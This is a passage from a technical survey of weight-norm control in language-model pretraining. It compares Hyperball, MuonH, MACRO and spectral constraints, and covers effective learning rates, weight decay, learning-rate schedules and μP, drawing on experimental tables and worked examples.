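With weights (10, 0), an update of (−1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the plain step gives (10.1, −0.1) and raises the norm from 10 to 10.1005, while the projected step gives (10, −0.1) and raises it only to 10.0005. According to *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026), AdamP applies this projection only to weights whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, which serves as a sign of scale invariance.

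Two later designs fix norms outright. EDM2, which Karras and colleagues developed for image generation in 2023, keeps each row of a weight matrix at a constant norm. According to Hägele and colleagues, this is meant to stop relative updates from shrinking during training and to balance them between layers. nGPT, a transformer from Loshchilov and colleagues (2024), scales the rows of some matrices, the columns of others, and the activations to length one.

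Fixing the weight norm sets the relative update size only if the length of the update is also controlled. Kosson and colleagues' "rotational" versions of standard optimisers therefore fix the weight norm and scale the updates so that their average length is proportional to it.

### A Hyperball step

Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues published in June 2026, controls both lengths exactly. It wraps around an existing optimiser and treats each matrix as follows:

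1. Before training, record the initial Frobenius norm R of the matrix.
2. At each step, let the base optimiser compute its update u.
3. Rescale u to length η·R and subtract it from W.
4. Rescale the result to norm R.

As a formula, this is

W ← R · (W − η·R·u/‖u‖) / ‖W − η·R·u/‖u‖‖.

With R = 10, η = 0.01, weights (10, 0) and an update of (0, −5), the optimiser first rescales the update to length 0.1, whatever its original length. Subtracting the rescaled update from the weights gives (10, 0.1), which has norm 10.0005. Rescaling the weights back to norm 10 gives about (9.9995, 0.1), a turn of 0.57° from where they started.

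Fromage's division restores the old norm exactly only when a step is perpendicular to the weights, whereas Hyperball's rescaling works for any step.

### Token savings and learning-rate transfer

Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball with Adam and Muon directions, calling the combinations AdamH and MuonH. Their main experiments trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with the Qwen3 architecture on one to eight times the Chinchilla budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimisers' losses.

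AdamW would need 20–30% more tokens to match MuonH, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. MuonH's advantage over AdamW grew with the length of training. Its loss was slightly higher than that of Muon with weight decay at first, but became lower as the learning rate fell.

The gain was less consistent on a public benchmark that fixes the model and data and counts the steps needed to reach a validation loss of about 3.28. The table shows the step counts, with the loss reached in brackets. NorMuon is a variant of Muon.

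| Base optimiser | With weight decay | With Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 (3.2790) | 4,875 (3.2741) |
| Muon | 3,325 (3.2790) | 3,325 (3.2782) |
| NorMuon | 3,250 (3.2789) | 3,250 (3.2778) |

Hyperball reduced the number of steps Adam needed by 13%. It didn't reduce the number for Muon, although Muon's final loss was slightly lower. On this task, well-tuned weight decay already gave Muon nearly all the benefit of explicitly fixing the weight norm.

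In the largest test, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand. MuonH differs from AdamW in both its base optimiser and its norm control, so the comparison does not separate Hyperball's contribution from Muon's.

The learning rate also transferred better between model sizes. Wen and colleagues varied depth from 4 to 512 layers in one sweep and width from 128 to 2,048 features in another. The best learning rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 in both sweeps for AdamH and MuonH, and by a factor of two to four for the versions with weight decay. Neighbouring learning rates in the tests differed by a factor of √2, so a shift of 1.4 was the smallest they could detect. One could therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a larger one, at least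 when the amount of training data stays the same, as it did in these sweeps.

### What the gains can absorb

Hyperball relies on trainable gains to supply any scale that fixed-norm weights can't, so it trains the gains with Adam. It also uses Adam for the embeddings, because their norms affect the function too.

The gains can do this exactly only for a matrix that directly follows a normalisation layer, which the output and down projections do not.

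In practice, the value at which the norm is fixed seems to matter little. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 600-million-parameter model at several fixed Frobenius norms. Perplexity stayed between 15.296 and 15.329, a difference of 0.2%, across a fivefold range of norms. The learned gains were smaller when the fixed norm was larger, as expected if the gains compensate for the norm.

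### Learnable magnitudes for rows and columns

Fixing weight norms also limits how a network can scale individual features. Under layer and RMS normalisation, the relative sizes of a matrix's rows and columns still affect the function, and the network may need to amplify some features and damp others. It cannot do this by changing row sizes if every row has a fixed norm. If only the Frobenius norm is fixed, one row can grow only when others shrink, and this adjustment uses up part of the rotation that the learning rate allows.

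The gains in normalisation layers provide some of this control, but Hägele and colleagues point out that a standard transformer has far fewer gains than its matrices have rows and columns. Their method, magnitude–direction decoupling (June 2026), writes each matrix as

W = diag(r) · Ŵ · diag(s).

Here Ŵ has a fixed norm, r holds one learnable magnitude for each row and s holds one for each column. For example, suppose a row of Ŵ is (0.6, 0.8), its row magnitude is 2 and the column magnitudes are 1 and 0.5. That row of W is then (1.2, 0.8). The magnitudes change only how the network learns, not which matrices it can represent.

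The update is easiest to follow with a single magnitude m, so that W = m·Ŵ. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The optimiser then performs four operations:

1. It divides W by m to recover Ŵ.
2. It uses the chain rule to obtain the gradient ⟨Ŵ, G⟩ for m and the gradient m·G for Ŵ.
3. It updates Ŵ with Adam or Muon and restores its fixed norm, while a separate Adam step with its own learning rate updates m.
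4. It multiplies the two together and stores the result as an ordinary weight matrix.

In an exactly scale-invariant block, the gradient G is perpendicular to the weight direction Ŵ, so the gradient for the magnitude m is zero. Learning a single magnitude can therefore help only where the invariance fails, but learning separate magnitudes for rows and columns can help even when the matrix as a whole is scale-invariant.

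Hägele and colleagues tested the design choices on a model with 181 million parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens, using Muon for the directions. Without learnable magnitudes, fixing the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix gave nearly the same loss. They chose to fix the norm of the whole matrix because this leaves the relative row sizes free. Adding learnable magnitudes lowered the loss noticeably, and using both row and column magnitudes worked best.

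Updating the magnitudes directly caused spikes in the loss, because their gradients can become very large when the magnitudes are near zero. Hägele and colleagues instead store an unrestricted number a and use log(1 + e^a) as the magnitude, which is always positive. Training was stable with this change. Removing the part of the gradient that lies along Ŵ made no measurable difference. Training without a warm-up lowered the loss, because the relative update is controlled from the first step, so a reduced learning rate only wastes early steps.

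Hägele and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 to 6.7 billion parameters, of which 270 to 810 million were active for each token. Their method with Muon reached AdamW's loss with roughly half the computation, though part of that saving comes from Muon's own advantage over AdamW. It also did better than ordinary Muon. These comparisons are less tightly controlled than the small-model tests, because they tuned the matrix learning rate on the smallest model and used different scaling rules to transfer it for their method and for the baselines. They also did not tune the learning rates of the embeddings, output head and gains.

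### Spectral spheres

An optimiser can also fix the spectral norm. Spectral sphere optimisation (SSO; Xie et al., 2026) constrains the spectral norm of both the weights and their updates. This takes more computation than a Frobenius constraint, because restoring the spectral norm requires finding the largest singular value, rather than making one pass over the entries. SSO also runs an inner loop within each training step.

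In May 2026, An and colleagues compared several constraints and proposed an optimiser, MACRO, that needs no inner loop. MACRO first removes the part of the momentum that points off the constraint surface. It then equalises the singular values of what remains as Muon does, takes a step of fixed relative size, and projects the weights back onto the surface.

The table shows validation perplexity for Qwen3-style models trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Each figure is an average over five runs.

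| Optimiser | Fixed norm | 240 million parameters | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | None | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH | Frobenius | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MuonH | Spectral | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| SSO | Spectral | 20.59 | 15.32 | Not tested |
| MACRO | Frobenius | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO | Spectral | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

Every constrained optimiser in the table did better than Muon, by between 0.3% and 1.1%. Neither the spectral nor the Frobenius constraint was consistently better. MACRO did better with the spectral constraint at the smallest size and with the Frobenius constraint at the two larger ones. MuonH did better with the Frobenius constraint at the two smaller sizes and with the spectral constraint at the largest. An and colleagues also tested constraints on individual rows and columns and found them worse than a Frobenius constraint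 at every learning rate, whereas Hägele and colleagues had found almost no difference.

Since quality was similar, the Frobenius norm is preferable because it takes less computation. MACRO with a Frobenius constraint took 1.6% longer than Muon. Without specially optimised code, SSO used 14% of the hardware's theoretical computing capacity, compared with 35% for the spectral version of MACRO.

The choice of norm mattered more when An and colleagues removed the standard normalisation layers with learnable gains from a 330-million-parameter model, keeping a few normalisations without gains. The best losses were 2.739 with a spectral constraint, 2.758 with a Frobenius constraint and 2.813 with unconstrained Muon. Unconstrained Muon diverged at the highest learning rate tested, while both constrained versions remained stable. Constraining the weights can therefore partly replace normalisation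 layers in keeping activations at a stable scale.

Adding weight decay to MACRO changed the loss by at most 0.001. If decay improved these models in some way other than through the weight norm, it should have lowered the loss here too.

### Updates that disappear in rounding

A fixed norm has another advantage that does not depend on scale invariance. Computers can store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Rounding cancels an update smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of the weight, so whether an update takes effect depends on its relative size.

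An and colleagues trained models with weights, gradients and optimiser state in bfloat16 instead of a 32-bit format. With Muon, validation loss rose by 1.15 for the 240-million-parameter model and by 0.94 for the 600-million-parameter model. With both versions of MACRO, it rose by between 0.02 and 0.05.

In the Muon run, the norm of one key matrix reached about 129 after 2,500 steps, while each update had a norm of about 0.32, so the relative update was about 0.25%, close to the rounding threshold. Weight decay could not correct the growth because the fraction it removed at each step was far below the threshold, so rounding cancelled it. With MACRO, the relative update follows the learning rate and approaches the threshold only near the end of the schedule.

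### Learning-rate schedules under fixed norms

The common warmup–stable–decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only towards the end. In ordinary training, growing weights often reduce the relative update even while the learning rate is constant. Fixing the norm removes this decline. Hägele and colleagues found that, under their constraint, WSD with a decay over the last 20% of training was far worse than linear decay.

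Graldi and colleagues (November 2026) developed a theory of how to distribute the turning over a run. Let ω_t be the share of the total relative movement that a schedule assigns to step t of T. They derived an upper limit on how far the expected final loss lies above its minimum. Once the total amount of movement has its best value, this limit is proportional to the square root of

ω_T + Σ_{k<T} ω_k² / (ω_{k+1} + … + ω_T).

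A term is large when its step makes up a large share of the movement and little movement remains to correct that step's errors. Graldi and colleagues proved that exactly one schedule minimises the sum, and that this schedule approaches linear decay to zero in long runs. For 20,000 steps, the sum is about 4/T under linear decay and 11.5/T under a constant schedule, so the constant schedule's upper bound on the final loss is about 1.7 times as high. Cosine decay comes close to the optimum, while WSD does worse.

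The proof assumes that the loss is convex along arcs of the sphere near its minimum and that each step follows a fresh, unbiased gradient. Training a language model with momentum does not meet these conditions, so the theory is useful there only if its predictions still hold.

Graldi and colleagues tested it on models with 124 and 720 million parameters, tuning the peak learning rate separately for each schedule and then running three random seeds. With Hyperball, linear and cosine decay ended at similar losses, and WSD was worse. Without Hyperball, WSD became competitive, and at 720 million parameters it clearly beat cosine decay. An earlier theory based only on learning rates wrongly predicted that cosine decay would do better in this case. The new theory predicted the right order once it included the expected growth of the weights.

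They then used the theory to design schedules for Adam and Muon without fixed norms or weight decay. Before training, they calculated the learning rates that would keep the relative step on the optimal curve as the weights grew. Because of this growth, the learning rate can have to keep rising even while the relative step falls. The calculated schedules beat tuned linear, cosine and WSD schedules in all three seeds. This is strong evidence that the relative step is the better quantity to schedule, since the learning rate could move in the opposite direction.

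### Fast early progress and the final loss

MuonH starts more slowly than Muon with weight decay but overtakes it later, which Xiao and colleagues attribute mainly to MuonH's larger angular steps. They could largely reproduce either optimiser's loss curve with the other by changing only the learning rate.

Wen and colleagues picture the loss as a river valley to explain a similar pattern in AdamW. Large steps bounce between its steep sides, which raises the loss, but they also move the weights faster along the valley floor. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing subsides and the progress along the floor shows up in the loss.

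Lowering the learning rate sooner should therefore make MuonH look better early in a run. Xiao and colleagues tried schedules of the form

η_t = η_0 · (1 − (t/T)^p).

With p = 0.4, the learning rate falls to 60% of its initial value after a tenth of the run and to 24% halfway through. With linear decay, it would be at 90% and 50% at those points. Training with p = 0.4 reached a validation loss of 3.28 in 3,150 steps, compared with 3,175 for another fast-decaying schedule.

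In further trials, however, aggressive decay helped MuonH early in training but later left it substantially worse than Muon with weight decay, and worse than MuonH with other schedules. The loss partway through a run is therefore a poor guide to which schedule will give the lowest final loss.

Fixing the norm also does not determine how the learning rate should depend on the length of training. For a run with k times as many tokens, Hägele and colleagues divide the learning rate by k^0.25, which lowers it by 16% for each doubling of the tokens. This worked better than dividing by √k in a brief check, but they consider the right exponent unsettled.

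### Letting the norm grow slowly

Growing weights shrink the relative step. If that decline is useful, holding the norm constant may be stricter than necessary. Glentis and colleagues tested a weaker control, MuonGS, which applies AdamP's projection to every Muon update and lets the norm grow. Each step is then perpendicular to the weights, so the norm grows no faster than about √t at a constant learning rate.

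To compare forms of norm control over a whole run, they add up the ratio of learning rate to weight norm across all steps:

C_T = Σ η_t / ‖W_t‖.

This total, C_T, limits how far the weights can move relative to their size. At a constant learning rate, C_T grows in proportion to T if the norm is fixed, and at least as fast as √T with MuonGS. Without norm control, Muon's updates could in the worst case all point outwards, so the norm would grow in proportion to t and C_T would grow only as log T.

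A higher learning rate does not fix this, because it also makes the weights grow faster. In a model with 160 million parameters, raising the learning rate 16-fold increased Muon's total after 20,000 steps only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with weight decay reached totals between 0.3 and 0.4 and perplexities of about 22.0, compared with 22.49 for the best run without decay. A larger total allows more movement but does not guarantee a lower loss.

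Glentis and colleagues compared MuonGS with MuonH on models of 160 and 400 million parameters, with up to eight times the Chinchilla budget. MuonGS had lower perplexity on the longer runs, where they estimate that MuonH would need up to 15% more tokens to match it. MuonGS also did better at both training lengths tested on a mixture-of-experts model with one billion parameters.

These results show that a constant norm is not essential, but they do not establish why MuonGS did better. Both optimisers used the same shape of schedule, but the growing norm made the relative step fall more steeply under MuonGS, which may explain some of its advantage. Running MuonH with the same sequence of relative steps as MuonGS would test this.

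### Use in published models

Explicit norm constraints have begun to appear in published models. Nemotron-Flash (2025) fixes the norms of its projection weights but not of its updates, which Wen and colleagues say is meant to make inference more efficient. Xiaomi released the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Graldi and colleagues cite the MiMo-V2.6 technical report as a sign that methods which control weight norms and directions separately are entering large-scale training, but they do not say which method Xiaomi used.

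Other developers still rely on weight decay at the largest scales. Reflection AI uses AdamC to control the weight norms of Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model. The largest model that Wen and colleagues report training with Hyperball is about a sixtieth of that size.

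## Experiments that match the ratio of learning rate to norm

If the size of a step relative to the weights determines its effect, two training runs with the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm at every step should have the same loss curve, even if their learning rates and norms differ. For AdamW and Muon, this ratio is the effective learning rate. In an exactly scale-invariant network, the matching loss curves would follow almost directly from the invariance. A standard transformer is not scale-invariant, largely because of its residual connections, so only an experiment can show how well the ratio predicts its loss.

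D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023). They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps with and without weight decay. They then repeated the run without decay, setting the learning rate so that its ratio to the norm of all the weights combined matched the run with decay. In 32-bit precision, the matched run's loss curve agreed closely with that of the run with decay, but in bfloat16 it had spikes. The result suggested that decay acts mainly through the effective learning rate, but it came from one small model with a single ratio for the whole network.

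### The matching protocol

Liu and colleagues made the test systematic in August 2026. Their comparison runs start from the same state as a reference run at the end of warm-up and then proceed as follows:

1. Take the reference run's ratio of learning rate to norm at each step.
2. Choose a different learning-rate schedule.
3. Divide the new learning rate by the ratio to get the norm that the matrix must have.
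4. After every optimiser step, rescale the matrix to that norm.

For example, if the reference run has a learning rate of 0.001 and a matrix of norm 10, the ratio is 0.0001. To match it, a comparison run with a learning rate of 0.002 must keep the matrix at norm 20.

In the comparison runs, the learning rate rose linearly, fell linearly or oscillated. All runs in a comparison had the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order. Liu and colleagues smoothed each loss curve and averaged its absolute difference from the reference over all steps after warm-up. The table shows this average. Signum moves each weight by the sign of its momentum. The linear-attention model replaces three of every four attention layers with a kind that needs less compute.

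| Model | Dataset | Optimiser | Rising rate | Falling rate | Oscillating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 124 million parameters | FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| Llama, 124 million | FineWeb | Muon | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |
| Llama, 124 million | FineWeb | Signum | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0049 |
| Llama, 1 billion | FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 145 million | FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0012 | 0.0019 | 0.0027 |
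| Qwen3, 145 million | C4 | AdamW | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |
| Qwen3, 145 million | OpenWebText | AdamW | 0.0035 | 0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Qwen3 mixture of experts, 586 million | FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0030 | 0.0041 | 0.0033 |
| Linear attention, 127 million | FineWeb | AdamW | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0032 |

Across the 26 comparisons, the median gap was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. The differences fluctuated around zero and did not build up over training. A small vision transformer (9.8 million parameters) trained to classify images gave similar gaps of about 0.0032.

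For scale, Liu and colleagues repeated the 124-million-parameter Llama run with different random seeds. Changing the initial weights produced an average gap of 0.011, and changing the data order produced one of 0.016. This comparison makes the match look somewhat better than it is, because matched runs share both seeds and so should differ less anyway. But shared seeds do not guarantee a small gap. When they froze the gains in a variant of the same model, runs with the same seeds and ratio differed by 0.018.

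### Changing only the learning rate

Because rescaling every matrix after each step is an artificial way to train, Liu and colleagues also let the norms evolve under ordinary training methods and adjusted only the learning rate. At each step, they set the learning rate to the target ratio times the current norm.

They tried to reproduce, without weight decay, an AdamW run that used a weight decay of 0.1. The two loss curves differed substantially with the original learning rate, but by an average of 0.0048 with the adapted one. Because the weights grew so much without decay, the adapted rate had to rise for most of the run, reaching about 0.04 before its final decline.

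They applied the same test to Hyperball. Because Hyperball normalises its update, the matching ratio is its learning rate divided by the norm of the raw update. Muon with weight decay matched the loss of Muon with Hyperball to within 0.0012 on average. That average excludes steps before 7,500, when the adapted learning rate was highest and the curves briefly differed. When Hyperball instead followed weight decay, the gap was 0.0025.

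In these runs, weight decay and Hyperball affected the loss mainly by changing the effective learning rate. The tests used only the 124-million-parameter model, so they are narrower than the main experiment.

### Predicting loss from the ratio

Matching requires a finished reference run. A formula that predicts the loss of a new run from its schedule is a harder test. Liu and colleagues used a functional scaling law, which models the loss at step k as

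L_k = L_∞ + S(t_k) + Σ_{j≤k} K(t_k − t_j) · η_j², with t_k = Σ_{j≤k} η_j.

L_∞ is the loss that remains however long training lasts. The term S represents progress and falls as the sum of the learning rates grows. The last term represents noise from each step, which fades as training continues, as described by the function K. A higher learning rate therefore speeds up progress in proportion to η but adds noise in proportion to η².

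They fitted the seven parameters of this law to four runs, once with the learning rate as η and once with the effective learning rate. They then predicted six other runs without refitting. The table shows the average root-mean-square error in the loss.

| Runs | Law with learning rate | Law with effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four runs used for fitting | 0.0183 | 0.0131 |
| Four new runs without Hyperball | 0.0239 | 0.0133 |
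| Two new runs with Hyperball | 0.2508 | 0.0212 |

The fit used no Hyperball runs. For the two Hyperball runs, the error was 11.8 times larger with the nominal learning rate, according to the paper's table, though its text also gives a factor of 12.9.

Part of this large factor comes from a difference in units. A Hyperball learning rate multiplies a normalised update, so the same number means something different under AdamW, and a law based on the nominal rate cannot correct for that. The four new runs without Hyperball are a fairer comparison, and on those runs using the effective learning rate reduced the error by 44%. The error of 0.0212 on the Hyperball runs also shows that one fitted law can cover a method of norm control that was absent from the fit.

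### Results that symmetry alone does not explain

Liu and colleagues found that the match got worse when they made their models more scale-invariant, whereas it should have improved if scale invariance alone caused it. Their standard models normalise queries and keys and have trainable gains. They removed the query–key normalisation and then also froze the remaining gains, which makes the model more scale-invariant because no trainable gains are left whose scale affects the function. The table shows the average gap in each case.

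| Version | Llama, 124 million parameters | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0032 |
| No query–key normalisation | 0.0052 | 0.0039 |
| No query–key normalisation, gains frozen | 0.0184 | 0.0065 |

Freezing the gains made the Llama gap 3.5 times larger. It also raised the gap to around 0.01 in the weight-decay test. Only the learning rate changed in that test, so the artificial rescaling of the weights did not cause the increase.

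The speed of the changes also affected the gap. Liu and colleagues made the learning rate and the weight norm oscillate together by 50% around their reference values, which kept their ratio constant. The gap was 0.0028 with two oscillations over the whole run and 0.0075 with 32. The difference in loss oscillated at the same frequency as the norm, so the faster changes caused temporary deviations rather than a lasting separation.

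Liu and colleagues suspect that something in the network takes time to compensate for the change in norm, but they do not identify the mechanism. The compensating rescalings described earlier suggest a candidate. In a pre-norm transformer with RMS normalisation and no biases, we can multiply every matrix by c, including the embeddings and the output head, without changing the function, provided we also divide by c the gains in front of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the output head. Each gain then cancels the factor c in the matrices applied directly after it, and normalisation removes the factor c from the residual stream.

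A run with larger matrices could therefore compute the same function as the reference run if its gains shrank in proportion. Frozen gains cannot shrink, and trainable gains would lag behind a norm that oscillates quickly. Query–key normalisation would help because it keeps the attention scores independent of the matrix norms while the gains adjust. An and colleagues found that learned gains were smaller when the fixed weight norm was larger, which fits this account. Tracking the gains during matched runs would test the account directly.

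### Matching angles and individual blocks

Xiao and colleagues matched the angle by which each step turns the weights, divided by the size of the optimiser's update. This quantity also accounts for steps that are not perpendicular to the weights. They recorded it during a run of Muon with Hyperball. Then, before each step of Muon with weight decay, they measured the weight norm, the size of the update and the angle between the weights and the update, and solved for the learning rate that would reproduce the recorded value. They also did the reverse, matching Muon with Hyperball to a recorded run of Muon with weight decay.

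In both directions the validation curves came to resemble their targets "to a substantial degree". The learning rate had to be corrected by different amounts in different layers. Liu and colleagues obtained close matches without the angle, so the extra precision it gives seems to matter little for the loss. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the correction is small after the start of training. Their experiments cover only dense models and versions of Muon.

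*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* matched the ratio separately for each block in a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 billion parameters, 110 million of them active per token. The aim was to explain why fixed-norm training beat weight decay under a cosine schedule but lost to it under a WSD schedule. Under cosine decay, the weights in the weight-decay run grew, so its effective learning rate fell early and its later progress slowed. Under WSD, the fixed-norm run stayed at its peak effective rate throughout the stable phase, so its loss fell slowly.

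When the fixed-norm run copied the weight-decay run's norms at every step and kept the same learning rate, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. This is weak evidence that the ratio is what matters, because the two runs had the same norms and learning rates, not just the same ratio. In a more demanding version, which kept the norms fixed and changed the learning rate to match the ratio, the losses differed by several thousandths, similar to the gaps in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

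The paper then looks for the best sequence of ratios. It models how well the weights align with the best direction. A larger step adds alignment in proportion to its size but destroys existing alignment in proportion to its square. Balancing the two gives a learning rate that falls as

1/√(1 + t/α),

where t is the number of steps since warm-up and α is a constant. After an adjustment to make it end near zero, this schedule reached a final training loss of 1.730 under fixed norms, compared with 1.740 for cosine decay. Schedules based on 1/t and 1/t² also reached 1.730, so the experiment does not single out the square root. When a run with weight decay received the same sequence of ratios, its loss followed the fixed-norm run closely, which supports designing schedules in terms of the ratio.

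The late part of the schedule mattered most. Switching six runs from other schedules to the new one for the last 30% of training removed 42% to 83% of their excess training loss.

### Equal loss does not mean equal models

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss. Two runs with the same loss curve can still have different weights, internal representations and abilities.

Agreement in training loss to within a few thousandths is a poor guide to how models will perform on particular tasks. The largest models in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* are an example, although their ratios of learning rate to norm did not match. These models have 35.7 billion parameters, with 790 million active for each token, and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The final training loss was 1.423 with weight decay and a cosine schedule, and 1.421 with fixed norms and the new schedule. Yet the model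 with fixed norms averaged 57.8 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for the one with weight decay, and its loss on separate evaluation data was 1.832, compared with 1.857.

### Runs with the same product of learning rate and decay

The ratio also explains a pattern that appears without deliberate matching. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained 164-million-parameter language models with AdamW on up to 100 billion tokens, using combinations of five learning rates and five decay coefficients.

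During the first 5 billion tokens, runs with the same learning rate had nearly the same loss curve, whatever their weight decay. Later, the curves grouped by the product of learning rate and weight decay, η·λ. For example, a run with η = 2⁻¹¹ and λ = 0.4 ended up on the same curve as one with η = 2⁻⁸ and λ = 0.05, although its learning rate was eight times lower.

Both groupings follow from the behaviour of weight norms described earlier, because the ratio is proportional to η before the norms settle and to √(ηλ) afterwards. Li and colleagues also fitted the long-term loss of runs with a constant learning rate. The part that depended on the settings grew as (ηλ)^0.46, close to the square root.

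With batches 16 times larger, the curves still grouped by learning rate alone after 100 billion tokens. Those runs had only about 12,500 steps, roughly as many as the small-batch runs took in their early phase. When ηλ = 0.00001, the settling time 1/(2ηλ) is 50,000 steps, so many of the norms were probably still far from equilibrium. When the runs began with small batches and switched to large ones partway through, the curves again grouped by the product ηλ.

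The pattern also affects tuning. In long runs, changing either the learning rate or the weight decay changes their product, so tuning one gives most of the benefit of tuning both. For runs with few steps, Li and colleagues recommend fixing the decay and tuning the learning rate.

### Extrapolating the best learning rate

A quantity that governs the loss should also follow a simpler trend as models and datasets grow. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for longer runs more accurately from the trend in the average relative update than from that of the learning rate.

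The relative measure also did better across model sizes. Yang and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for the 707-million-parameter model from smaller models trained on the same amount of data, using about 21% of the full run's compute. The full run would have needed 7.9% more compute to reach the best loss with the learning rate predicted from the nominal trend, and 2.2% more with the one predicted from the relative trend. When the smaller runs used 55% of the full run's compute, these figures were 1.3% and 1.2%, so the choice of measure hardly mattered.

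Yang and colleagues argue that slowly settling norms cause the error in the nominal trend. If so, the error should disappear when the optimiser fixes the norm. They tested this with AdamH on a model with 64 million parameters. The best learning rates fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the amount of data, with a correlation of −0.9994. They did not test other architectures or larger models.

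### Why weight decay helps late in training

Weight decay often raises a language model's loss for most of a training run and lowers it only near the end. Protection against overfitting cannot explain the lower final loss. D'Angelo and colleagues trained on fresh data throughout and found almost no difference between training loss and loss on new data, even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss.

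One explanation is that decay limits the growth of the weights, which keeps the effective learning rate higher and the relative steps larger for longer. Noise from these larger steps hides the extra progress until the learning rate falls, as in Wen and colleagues' river-valley picture. The run with decay then overtakes the run without it.

D'Angelo and colleagues found direct evidence of this hidden progress. They took partly trained models and continued training them with a tiny learning rate, which removes most of the noise. A model with weight decay could start this phase with a higher loss than one without it and still finish with a lower loss.

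Liu and colleagues also tested the prediction that the benefit of weight decay needs enough time at a low learning rate to appear. They trained a 135-million-parameter model under WSD schedules with the same peak learning rate and total length. When the learning rate fell over the last 10% of training, the run with weight decay still ended with a higher loss than the run without it. When the learning rate fell over the last 30%, the loss of the run with weight decay fell below that of the other run by the end.

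They also checked whether the benefit came from small weights themselves. In one run they set the weight norms by hand to roughly follow those of a run with a weight decay of 0.3 at first, then grow faster late in training. This kept the early steps large and made the late steps smaller. The final loss was lower than with weight decay, even though the weights ended up larger.

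## When the relative size of a change misjudges its effect

The matched runs shared their initial weights and data order, so their updates probably pointed in similar directions. Two updates of equal relative size can have very different effects if they point in different directions. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4) and input (1, 0) outputs 3. Adding either (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5) changes the weights by 10% of their norm, but the first raises the output by 17%, to 3.5, while the second leaves it at 3.

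### How updates line up with a layer's inputs

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe this effect with two ratios. Let the columns of X be a layer's inputs for a batch of examples, so that the layer outputs W·X. The update alignment and the weight alignment are

‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖·‖X‖) and ‖W·X‖ / (‖W‖·‖X‖).

Each lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the rows of the matrix point along the inputs. Dividing the first by the second gives the alignment ratio, and

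relative feature change = alignment ratio × relative update.

In the example, the weight alignment is 0.6 and the two updates have alignments of 1 and 0. The alignment ratios are therefore 1.67 and 0, which give the changes of 17% and zero.

In a wide layer, a small relative weight change can cause a much larger relative change in the output. A random row of 2,048 weights is nearly perpendicular to any given input, and the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√2048, or 0.022. An update that points exactly along the input has a cosine of 1, which is about 45 times as large, so a relative update of 1% changes the output by about 45%. A random update of the same size typically changes it by about 1%.

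### Warm-up and early feature changes

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi had already run into this problem in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024), when they studied why the first updates are too large without a warm-up. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps.

Adam was part of the reason warm-up helped, because its correction for starting the gradient average at zero lengthens the early steps. With random gradients and an averaging rate of 0.9, the first step is 4.4 times as long as later ones. The researchers therefore switched to a variant of Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of its momentum, and fixed the length of every step. Warm-up still helped. Fixing the angle each neuron's weights turn through reduced that benefit but did not eliminate it.

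The features were still changing too fast at the start because different examples have similar gradients early in training, so one update pushes the outputs for many inputs in the same direction. Later the gradients differ more and partly cancel. When the researchers scaled each step to keep the predicted relative feature change constant, warm-up no longer helped, though the final loss was slightly worse. Combining fixed angles with higher momentum also removed the need for warm-up. They still recommend a short warm-up because they tested only small models.

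### Why μP's assumptions hold only briefly

Alignment also matters for learning-rate transfer, which means tuning the learning rate on a narrow model and reusing it on a wide one. The maximal update parameterisation (μP), a widely used set of rules for doing this, assumes that the update alignment does not depend on width, because each example's gradient for a neuron is a multiple of that neuron's input. But the weight alignment falls as 1/√C for a layer with C inputs. The alignment ratio therefore grows as √C, so relative updates must shrink as 1/√C to keep the feature changes the same.

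*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) reaches a matching result using norms. In very wide networks, the Frobenius norm of a hidden layer's updates stays constant as the width n grows, while the Frobenius norm of its initial weights grows as √n. Under Adam, μP therefore divides the learning rate by m when the layer becomes m times wider.

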